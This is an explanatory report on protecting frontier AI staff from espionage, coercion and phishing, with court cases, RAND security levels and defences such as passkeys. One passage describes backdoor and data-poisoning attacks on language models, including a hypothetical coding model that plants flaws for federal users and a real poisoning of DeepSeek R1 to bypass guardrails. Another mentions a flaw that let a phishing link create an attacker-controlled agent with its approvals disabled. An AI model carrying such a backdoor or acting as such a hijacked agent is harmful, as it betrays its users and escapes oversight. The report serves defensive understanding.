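# Protecting AI company staff from espionage, extortion and attack, and reporting threats to government

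## Which AI employees are worth targeting, and why?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models of their time. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs a description of the model's structure, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The company cannot monitor how the stolen copy is used or refuse requests made to it.

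Companies guard weights with encryption, access controls and locked data centres, but each of these defences must let some people through. Researchers need the model to improve it, and administrators hold the keys. An attacker who cannot break the encryption can therefore look for someone who is able to decrypt the weights. Security specialists call anyone with authorised access an insider, whether loyal, careless, recruited or coerced. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, since any one of them can be enough to get the weights.

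Attackers can also reach staff in places where the company has little control. The breach at LastPass, a password manager, began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Approaching a person is also less risky than it may seem because, as RAND points out, the people behind an approach need not reveal who they are or what they want. They can pose as anyone and fit their story to the target, for example by telling an employee who thinks AI is advancing too quickly about a plan that would supposedly slow it down. An employee who reports the approach will therefore identify the wrong party.

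### What each kind of access opens

An employee's value to an attacker depends on what they can access and the harm that access makes possible. Theft means copying something the company holds, such as model weights. Disclosure means passing on knowledge, sometimes unknowingly. Sabotage means changing a system so that it fails or secretly works for someone else. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that government and industry have paid more attention to secrecy than to integrity, by which they mean keeping AI systems free of secret or unauthorised changes.

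Anyone trying to steal model weights would obviously target the employees who can read or move them. Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many employees should have this access. Some said a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The size of the weights gives some protection, because nobody can memorise terabytes of data and a company has a fair chance of noticing someone copying it. Even so, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered.

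Researchers know algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These can be explained in a sentence or two, so a rival can learn one over dinner. The harm comes from disclosure, which can result from payment, elicitation (drawing out sensitive information through seemingly innocent conversation) or an ordinary change of job.

A saboteur needs access to the training and release pipeline, the chain of steps from raw data to a published model. In post-training, a late step, the company shows a trained model examples of how it should respond. Most of these examples come from private sources, so tampering with them generally takes an insider, who can study the company's filters and write poisoned examples that pass. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this material less strictly than the public data they use earlier. They also worry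 that someone could simply replace the finished weights with a doctored set. They note that Anthropic researchers used just 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off), though in models of at most 13 billion parameters, well below frontier size.

Banerjee and Aarne open with a hypothetical case in which sabotage reaches national-security systems. In 2028, Chinese intelligence officers send staff at a leading AI company spear-phishing messages, each written to deceive one chosen person, and capture the logins of several engineers who work on the early stages of training. They use this access to work out which data the company's filters let through, then flood public code repositories with poisoned examples. The company's next coding model behaves normally for most customers, but when it detects naming styles peculiar to US federal contractors, it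 adds subtle flaws to the code, rarely enough to look like ordinary errors. Defence contractors and government agencies install the code, and the attackers use the flaws to take administrative control of military systems. The company's researchers find the tampering nine months after the model's release.

That story is fiction, but a small part of it has happened. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way to bypass the model's safety guardrails. The attack did not require an employee, but an insider could make such an attack more precise, because an outsider cannot control which poisoned data get through the filters.

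Some staff install, update or support models that governments run, sometimes on classified networks. They could disclose what officials use the models for, or pass on a tampered update. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works in every test but then fails to engage a target carrying a certain mark. The number of these staff has probably grown along with government AI contracts. Banerjee and Aarne cite figures showing that the potential value of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

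Executives know the company's plans, such as what it will release and when, and what it has told governments in confidence, so the usual harm from targeting them is disclosure. But Banerjee and Aarne also single out senior leaders as possible saboteurs, because they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and they may influence any internal review. Junior engineers have less authority but work directly on the training data, where fewer people watch them.

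Assistants, contractors and cleaners may be worth targeting even if they have no technical access. An assistant reads an executive's mail and diary, and a cleaner is alone in the room with the computers. RAND stresses that a person's job need not involve the sensitive system, because access to the room is enough. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a device costs as little as $180. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Hackers who took tens of millions of security-clearance records from the US Office of Personnel Management got in with a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor. Such access can lead to theft, disclosure or sabotage, depending on whose computer or account is compromised.

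### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

How well a company must guard these people depends on who wants what they have. RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that later work has built on. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior information-security staff at frontier AI companies and six government national-security specialists. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level (SL) that should stop each class.

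| Attacker class | Operation of roughly this size | Typical actors | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders with far smaller means | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
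| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support built up over decades | The most capable states, for their few top priorities | SL5 |

The claims are weaker for the higher security levels. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most standard operations in its class, whereas one could "plausibly" claim the same of a system at SL5, which RAND judged not yet achievable in 2024. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

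RAND's researchers put insiders in the same class as large criminal groups because they estimate that defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment. SL2 therefore leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 trains its staff, enforces strong passwords and guards its data centres, but may have no systematic protection against a bribed researcher. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and tighter limits on who may access the weights.

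Proactive physical protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material comes later still, only at SL5. That order is reasonable for a scale built around the theft of weights, but it fits poorly with RAND's own remark that even minor criminals, with far less than a billion dollars, can find out where a person lives and threaten to stab them.

The same researchers listed 38 attack routes in nine categories, most of them digital or physical. Attacks that work on people, including bribery, extortion and the planting of employees, fall under human intelligence. Bribery is not always easy to separate from willing cooperation. Robert Hanssen, who spied inside the FBI, claimed to have done it purely for money, while Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, acted on her political views. Some people who take a bribe do not see it as one, for instance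 when it is paid as a fee for trying out a new product. Extortion relies on a threat to the employee or their family instead of a benefit.

Planting an employee is slower and costs more. A state trains someone in advance and helps them become a strong applicant. Because many organisations filter candidates by similar criteria, it can do this before it has picked a company. RAND gives the example of Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's institute for biological research, who passed information to the Soviet Union. The remaining routes in this category go through the organisation itself. An investor or partner builds up leverage until the company has to grant access, or the company's leaders knowingly sell access. Experts gave widely varying estimates of how feasible human routes are for different attackers, but agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

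### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the same organisation, extended the scale from weights to know-how. It kept the five attacker classes and added five parallel levels for insights, which build on the levels for weights. A company may reasonably aim for different levels on the two, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights. The list of attack routes grew by six to 44, and the additions include elicitation, former employees and shoulder surfing (reading a screen over someone's shoulder). Seduction, which had no entry of its own in 2024, now has one among the human routes.

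Model weights are stored in known places, so starting at SL2 the 2024 benchmark has companies keep them on servers and off laptops, which removes whole groups of attacks. Companies can't write an equivalent rule for an insight, because the same insight may exist in code, a design document, a slide for management and someone's memory. Many techniques are also useless until a large number of engineers know them, and each of those engineers is another possible target.

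Some of the most valuable ideas are also compact enough to steal easily. Participants in the study mentioned the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as something that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Photographing a whiteboard through a window can also capture an insight, though it could never capture terabytes of data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments at 46 companies in eight countries in which hired testers looked for sensitive information on screens and desks. The testers got some in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

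Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Those gains are large. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But a training method is of little use to a group without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, unless the group can sell it. This suggests that a researcher who knows a valuable method has more to fear from a state or a large competitor than from an ordinary criminal gang.

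The participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat to insights. They also thought an OC1 amateur could use some routes, including former employees and social engineering (manipulating staff into helping an attack). The participants were 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed separately. Their conclusions are judgements rather than a count of thefts, and their backgrounds seem to have influenced them. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted the value of costly physical measures such as soundproof rooms, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential.

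### What former officials told Congress

Former US officials made a related argument to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the 11 September attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, around "who holds the keys", because the government is no longer the only one holding them.

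H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said this work had fallen far behind because the campaign against terrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to embed spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the committee that the range of targets had widened, especially to private companies. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said many individual states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

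These are former officials' views about priorities, and none of the remarks that Defense One quotes describes a foreign service approaching a particular AI employee. Defense One also points out that the White House has directed national security agencies to help protect American AI from foreign threats, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum technology.

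### Deceived, recruited, coerced or attacked

A company that files all of this under "insider threat" will tend to buy one remedy, usually monitoring, for people in quite different situations.

A deceived employee believes that they are doing their job or being friendly when they type a password into a false login page or explain a technique to a pleasant stranger at a conference. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no ill intent. These employees need systems that can withstand a single mistake, and they need to know what is secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that researchers may not recognise which technical details their employer protects and which they could publish.

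Training does not stop an employee who has already agreed to help an adversary. Recruited employees act for money, conviction or a grudge, even if they are wrong about whom they serve. Suitable protections are vetting (checking a person's background, ties and vulnerabilities before and during sensitive access) and rules that stop one person from doing serious damage alone. Checks at hiring matter more for planted employees, who are loyal to someone else before their first interview.

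A coerced employee helps an attacker unwillingly, because someone is threatening them or people close to them. Attackers often create this leverage themselves. RAND describes them persuading someone to copy a single file as a trivial favour, then revealing that it was a serious offence and threatening to turn the person in. This can turn a deceived employee into a coerced one in an afternoon. Heavy monitoring can backfire here, because an employee who expects to be dismissed or prosecuted has a strong reason to keep quiet and copy the next file. Coerced employees need a safe way to ask for help early, and protection for their family if the threat extends to them.

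An attacker can break into an employee's home, take their laptop or hurt them without the employee agreeing to anything, so loyalty and training don't change the outcome much. The relevant protections are guards, secure homes, the police, and keeping sensitive material off devices that leave the building. Encrypting the laptop helps, but a hidden camera in a hotel room can record the password as the employee types it.

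## How do spies approach and recruit AI employees?

It makes more sense for a spy to start with a harmless request and ask for secrets later, because most engineers would refuse an outright request and some would report it. Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI assistant director responsible for counterintelligence, described this pattern in a 2026 video that the law firm Steptoe summarised. Foreign intelligence officers and people working for them pose as a legitimate business and ask for something innocuous, such as a research paper or a policy analysis, then later ask for classified or proprietary material. Rozhavsky said that online approaches have largely replaced the tactics of spy films, but one of the most detailed accounts of an approach to an AI employee takes place in a gym.

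### From a first meeting to a hold

An attacker first has to choose whom to approach. Conference talks, names on papers and professional networking profiles show who works on what, and a company logo on a jacket identifies an employee in public. The attacker also looks for personal details, because a hobby gives a stranger a reason to start talking and a debt or a secret may be useful later. Randy Watt, whose consulting firm assesses threats for companies, said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint that attackers may look for personal secrets as well as technical ones, so that they can exploit or blackmail people.

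The spy then has to make the meeting look accidental. Early in 2026, a woman started talking to an engineer from Google's AI division while he was exercising at a gym in New York. She said she came from a small Californian town near his hometown and liked climbing, as he did. The engineer turned down her dinner invitation but met her again the next day near his hotel. The coincidences made him suspicious, and he told Google's security team, which later informed him that she was very probably a spy. The story comes from a New York Times investigation summarised by the Italian outlet Key4biz.

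If the security team was right, someone had found out where the engineer came from, what he did in his spare time and where he was staying. A second meeting would also have been useful, because it turns a stranger into an acquaintance. But "very probably" is the company's judgement, and Key4biz does not name the woman, report an arrest or say whom she might have worked for. Two people from the same part of California can also meet in New York by accident. The engineer did not have to settle this before reporting the odd coincidence to people who could compare it with other reports.

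Once the two are talking, the attacker can try elicitation. In one of OpenAI's training scenarios, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. A skilled attacker may not need to ask questions, and can instead say something slightly wrong about how companies train their models and wait for an expert to correct it. If the attacker wants a technique that can be explained in two sentences, the operation might end here without the employee ever learning that it took place.

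To get model weights or internal documents, the attacker has to move from asking the employee questions to asking them to do things. A paid research paper is a good first request because experts often write reports for consultancies, and the employee may be flattered to be asked. The work also gives the attacker an excuse to stay in touch, a way to pay the employee, and some idea of how carefully they treat confidential matters.

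The requests can then escalate in steps that each seem small. For example, a client might first ask an engineer to summarize published work on making models cheaper to run, then ask which of those methods the leading companies use, and then ask for a figure that only an employee could know. Giving that figure may break the engineer's contract, even though nobody has asked them to steal anything.

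In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors said he was paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom. The case suggests that spies may also recruit AI company employees who have access to user accounts but not to model weights.

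Earlier favours give the attacker a hold over the employee once the employee has more to lose by stopping than by continuing. The fee that looked like consulting income is now a record of payment for confidential material, and the attacker only has to mention it. The discussion of coercion below covers how blackmail works from that point. Reporting is easiest for the employee before the first breach, when there is nothing to confess, and the Google engineer reported at that stage.

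Some operations skip most of these steps. A person with a grievance may volunteer to spy, and a willing recruit does not need a threat to keep going. Knowing the sequence mainly helps employees recognize which requests should make them stop, because each request looks reasonable compared with the one before.

### Who the attacker pretends to be

Rozhavsky singled out two disguises, AI-generated personas (invented people with convincing profiles and messages) and online consulting companies. Both let an attacker present the approach as a business opportunity. Steptoe notes that fraudulent companies and their messages now often look credible and contain no language errors, which makes clumsy English and thin websites much less useful as warning signs. An employee can still check that a client exists by using sources the client didn't supply, such as a phone number found independently.

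An officer who travels to a conference can talk to only a few people and risks arrest, whereas one who runs fake recruiter profiles from abroad can write to hundreds and pursue those who answer. The attacker loses little if most people ignore the message. This helps explain why spies may approach employees with no obvious importance.

Some foreign actors get hired themselves, so they don't need to recruit an employee, at least at first. According to Rozhavsky, they take remote jobs at American companies to reach sensitive data and systems. Accomplices in the United States provide computers or network connections that hide the worker's location, and the schemes commonly use stolen American identities.

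A honey trap uses romance or sex to gain a target's trust or to collect material for blackmail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all warned staff about seduction. OpenAI illustrates the risk with a story in which a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a red-haired woman, then a young man. The story seems meant to show that a service will respond to a refusal by sending someone else.

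Key4biz reports that some companies have discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences. This seems a poor remedy, because it would penalise staff for being unmarried, and a married employee may be easier to blackmail with a compromising photograph. It also would not have protected the engineer in New York, who met the woman at a gym in his own country.

### A job offer from abroad

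The best-documented theft by an employee in the AI industry involved a job offer. Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, is a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the infrastructure of its AI data centres. He copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the indictment. As NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports, the files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a custom networking component.

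While Ding was still at Google, a young Chinese technology company called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. He visited the company in late 2022 and began attending investor meetings around December. The next year he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. A document he circulated in November 2023 referred to Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about either company. They also said that an intern used his identification card while he was in China so that he would appear to be in the office.

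In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai for attracting experts from overseas. He wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", according to trial evidence reported in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). That December, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

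A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. A later indictment, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, raised the trade secret counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as benefiting the People's Republic of China, and Rozhavsky called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

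Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven economic espionage convictions on 20 August. His seven trade-secret convictions stand. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found that no rational jury could have been sure of such knowledge or intent between May 2022 and April 2023. Some of the strongest evidence of a link to Beijing, including the talent-plan application, dates from months after that period.

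On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was, and told the court that Ding "knew very well what he was doing".

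MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department had sanctioned his business network. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) put the number of sanctioned entities at five. The government can impose sanctions without a criminal conviction, so they do not reinstate the espionage counts. Ding can accurately be called a convicted thief of trade secrets, but not a convicted spy for China.

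On either press account, Ding was already taking files when the Rongshu job came up. NDTV Profit puts his talks about the job around June 2022, and Mint puts the offer several months after the copying began. He looks more like someone preparing to start a business with his employer's designs than someone who slowly gave in to a foreign service's handler, although the dates don't rule out earlier contact. Training staff to spot strangers in gyms would not have caught him, because no stranger had to deceive him. A foreign job offer is also usually legal to make and to accept.

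### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that on 28 September 2026 he hid a recording device behind a television in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting. The case is still before the courts.

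OpenAI called the device advanced. The Justice Department, quoted by The National, described it as a thumb-sized development board with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and a memory card slot. The hardware is little help in determining who, if anyone, was behind it. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used chatbot-based tools to look up places in the headquarters and to learn how to build, disguise and remotely operate recording equipment. OpenAI told the FBI about the device and said that it had used its own AI models to identify the employee who had planted it.

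On 5 October security cameras filmed Alfozan in the conference room again. He allegedly came to check on the device, according to RMF24, but was planting one, according to the caption to the footage in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The same day guards found a bag elsewhere in the building containing his wallet, his documents and a second, similar device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, according to most accounts (The National gives 8 October), and OpenAI dismissed him the day he was arrested.

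Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with a single offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that he was not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

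Possible evidence of recruitment emerged during the argument over bail. Prosecutors said Alfozan had often exchanged WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who allegedly offered him a chance to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also said he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and used an internal OpenAI tool to ask about meetings with a Saudi ministry and with HUMAIN, the state AI company. These allegations appear in UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays reporting by Fortune. The defence stressed that Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship.

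The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's bail and promised not to issue him travel documents, but the offer seems to have hurt his case. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk, reasoning that a $1 million guarantee means less when the defendant may have access to far larger sums. Prosecutors also told the court that a member of the Saudi military had booked and paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son.

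In a November filing, prosecutors said that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, and that many involved "what may be trade secrets". He had allegedly uploaded some to Dropbox and made AI transcripts sorted by date. Investigators also reported finding photographs of a confidential document about a strategic partnership. If both this account and the earlier timeline are right, most of the recordings must have come from something other than the device behind the television, which was in place for only two days.

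Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Engadget also reported that Judge Chhabria, who had overturned Ding's espionage convictions, doubted whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge. On 24 November the court granted him bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan had to provide $500,000 of the $1 million bond himself, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

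The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, arguing that his Saudi connections still gave him a reason to flee. The court set a hearing for 1 p.m. on 3 December. His lawyer answered that he was complying fully with his release conditions and was not a flight risk, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). When that report appeared, Alfozan was free on bond and the court had not yet ruled. The trial is expected in January 2027, according to The National.

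Prosecutors have said they have no evidence that Alfozan acted for a foreign government, according to Key4biz. A Saudi engineer can know officials and hear about jobs at home without spying for anyone. The alleged searches about Saudi meetings are harder to explain innocently, but the allegation comes from filings meant to keep him in custody, and no jury has tested it. Even if prosecutors prove that every alleged recording was made, they would still have to show who the recordings were meant for before anyone could call this a recruitment.

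### How common is infiltration?

Neither the Ding case nor the Alfozan case has so far produced a lasting conviction for spying on an AI company for a foreign state. Courts have established one large theft of trade secrets, and prosecutors have alleged secret recording. The gym approach remains a suspicion, though one that a company's security team considered strong. These cases show that AI staff have access to secrets and are sometimes willing to take them, but they cannot show how many others are doing so.

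One reason is that cases come to light when spies fail. Ding copied files for almost a year and stayed at Google for another seven months, while OpenAI found the device in its conference room after two days. An insider who needs no device and copies nothing might never appear in a court record. An employee who enjoyed dinner with a friendly climber would also have had no reason to call the security team.

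The number of cases also depends on how hard governments look. The Trump administration dismantled the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce departments against technology theft and export violations. The strike force had brought criminal proceedings in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House answered criticism by pointing to a 42 per cent rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025. A change in either number could reflect more spies, more investigators, or different choices about which cases to bring. Official counts of suspicious contacts, such as the roughly 2,900 that a US defence agency recorded in the 2025 fiscal year, have the same weakness and cover only companies and universities with security clearance.

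In early November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American companies from foreign spying. Key4biz notes that the announcement came a week after the New York Times published its first article about ties between Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Alice Huang. Key4biz reports no charge against either of them, and the reported ties do not prove that anyone spied.

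The closest thing to trend data is an estimate by a member of Google's security team, reported by Key4biz, that suspected honey traps had almost doubled in a year, with many aimed at the AI division. Someone in that position sees reports that outsiders don't, so the estimate deserves some weight. But Key4biz gives no starting number, so we can't tell whether cases rose from four to eight or from 400 to 800.

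The number of reports is roughly the number of real approaches multiplied by the share that staff notice and report, plus false alarms. Suppose there were 40 real approaches in each of two years. If staff reported one in ten in the first year and one in five in the second, reports would double from four to eight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic issued new warnings to staff in 2026, which probably raised both the share reported and the number of false alarms. The number of real approaches may well have risen too. The estimate does not distinguish between these explanations, and it counts attempts rather than spies who got in.

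Other estimates come from people whose work gives them a reason to see a large problem. Watt told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but his firm sells security assessments and the Journal's report gives no data to support the ratio. Austin Berglas, who used to run the FBI's cyber division in New York, said that the publicly known cases are only a small part of the total. Some cases probably do stay hidden, since companies can dismiss people quietly and investigators can watch a suspect without charging them, but that is no basis for estimating how many.

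The boldest claim comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026 over the dangers of rapid AI development. He said on a podcast that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. When the host, Patrick Bet-David, asked how sure he was, he answered "90% sure". NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* called this an explosive revelation but reported no evidence for it beyond his view that the companies do little vetting. Weak vetting would make infiltration easier, but it would not show that infiltration has happened. Coxon knows both companies from the inside, but a researcher would not normally see their counterintelligence files.

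Coxon's figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it concerns whether there are any spies at all, and almost every employee could still be loyal. If we assume for simplicity that each person in a company of 5,000 has the same independent probability *q* of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is 1 − (1 − *q*)^5000. This reaches 90 per cent when *q* is about one in 2,200, which means an average of between two and three spies in the whole company.

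A usable rate would require different evidence, which companies could collect by sending hired testers to approach a random sample of their own staff. The office study cited earlier used testers in a similar way, to look at screens and desks. These tests would measure how many employees give something away and how many report the approach. They would not count real spies, but a company that found its staff reported only one test approach in ten could stop treating a year with few reports as evidence of safety.

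## How do phishing and account theft reach AI employees?

Phishing messages trick people into giving up a password or running malicious software, and spear phishing aims them at one chosen person. An attacker who steals an employee's login this way doesn't need to befriend, pay or frighten anyone. The attacker's activity on the company's systems then looks like the employee's, at least until the attacker does something the employee would not.

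### From a public profile to a company login

Suppose an attacker picks an engineer who works on training at a frontier AI company. Her latest paper lists her co-authors, and a conference programme shows when she will be travelling. Code she published years ago includes her personal email address. A data broker, which collects personal details and sells them, has her mobile number, her home address and the names of her relatives. None of this requires hacking, and an AI model can do most of the searching.

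An attacker writes to an employee's personal address, where her company's filters can't scan the message. The email appears to come from a co-author who wants her to check a figure before a deadline, and it includes a link to a supposed shared document. The link opens a copy of Google's login page, at an address that differs from the real one by a few characters. When she types her password, the attacker's server passes it to Google, which requires a one-time code. The fake page prompts her for the code, and the server passes that on too.

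Google then issues a session token, a string of characters that keeps a browser logged in. The attacker saves the token and shows her a harmless document. Someone with a valid token can skip the login screen, as Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* explains in its account of a break-in described below. Changing the password may not help unless the service also cancels the open sessions.

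An engineer's personal mailbox can help an attacker reach company systems. It may contain work documents she forwarded to herself, and her browser may have saved work passwords to the same account. In 2023, attackers used a password saved this way to reach customers' files at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop and saved the company password there. Okta concluded that the attackers had probably compromised that account or a personal device. An attacker with the engineer's mailbox can also reply to her colleagues in an existing conversation, from her own address.

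### Why a passkey stops the relay

An authenticator app and the website share a secret, which each combines with the current time to calculate the same six-digit one-time code. The code usually changes every 30 seconds. The website checks only whether the code is right, so the code works whether the engineer enters it or a criminal's server forwards it seconds later. Codes sent by text message have the same weakness.

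Logging in with a passkey involves no code that an attacker could forward. When the engineer registers a passkey, her device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for that website. The website gets the public key, and the private key stays on a hardware key or in her phone or password manager. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key. The browser adds the address of the page she is visiting to the signed data. On a fake page, the browser finds no passkey for that address, so it doesn't offer one. Even if the attacker obtained a signature there, it would contain the wrong address and the real website would reject it.

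In July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received text messages in under a minute that linked to a fake company login page. The messages went to personal and work phones, and some went to employees' relatives. The page was built to relay passwords and one-time codes to the attackers. Three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because Cloudflare required hardware keys. Attackers did breach Twilio, a communications company that received very similar messages around the same time.

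Attackers can still get around passkeys. Many websites let a user who has lost a passkey log in by text message instead, and an attacker can claim to have lost it. Passkeys that synchronise between devices are only as secure as the Apple, Google or password-manager account that stores them. Malware on a laptop can also copy a session token after a secure login.

An attacker can sometimes use an employee's open session without stealing anything. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) described such a flaw in OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The security company Zenity Labs found that if an employee clicked a ChatGPT link, it could create an agent that the attacker controlled, with the employee's access and the agent's approval steps switched off. OpenAI had fixed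 the flaw by 8 June 2026. The finding concerned business users generally, but people who build AI agents are also likely to use them at work.

### Campaigns aimed at AI staff

The clearest public example of spear phishing against AI specialists dates from May 2024. *Artificial Sweetener* (2024), by the security company Proofpoint, describes emails sent from a free account to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The emails used an AI-themed story to persuade recipients to open a compressed file. A shortcut in the file displayed a decoy document while installing SugarGh0st, a remote access tool that gives an attacker control of the computer. The tool is a variant of an older program popular with Chinese-speaking hackers. Proofpoint thought the attackers might want non-public information about generative AI, but did not attribute the campaign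 to a particular state with high confidence.

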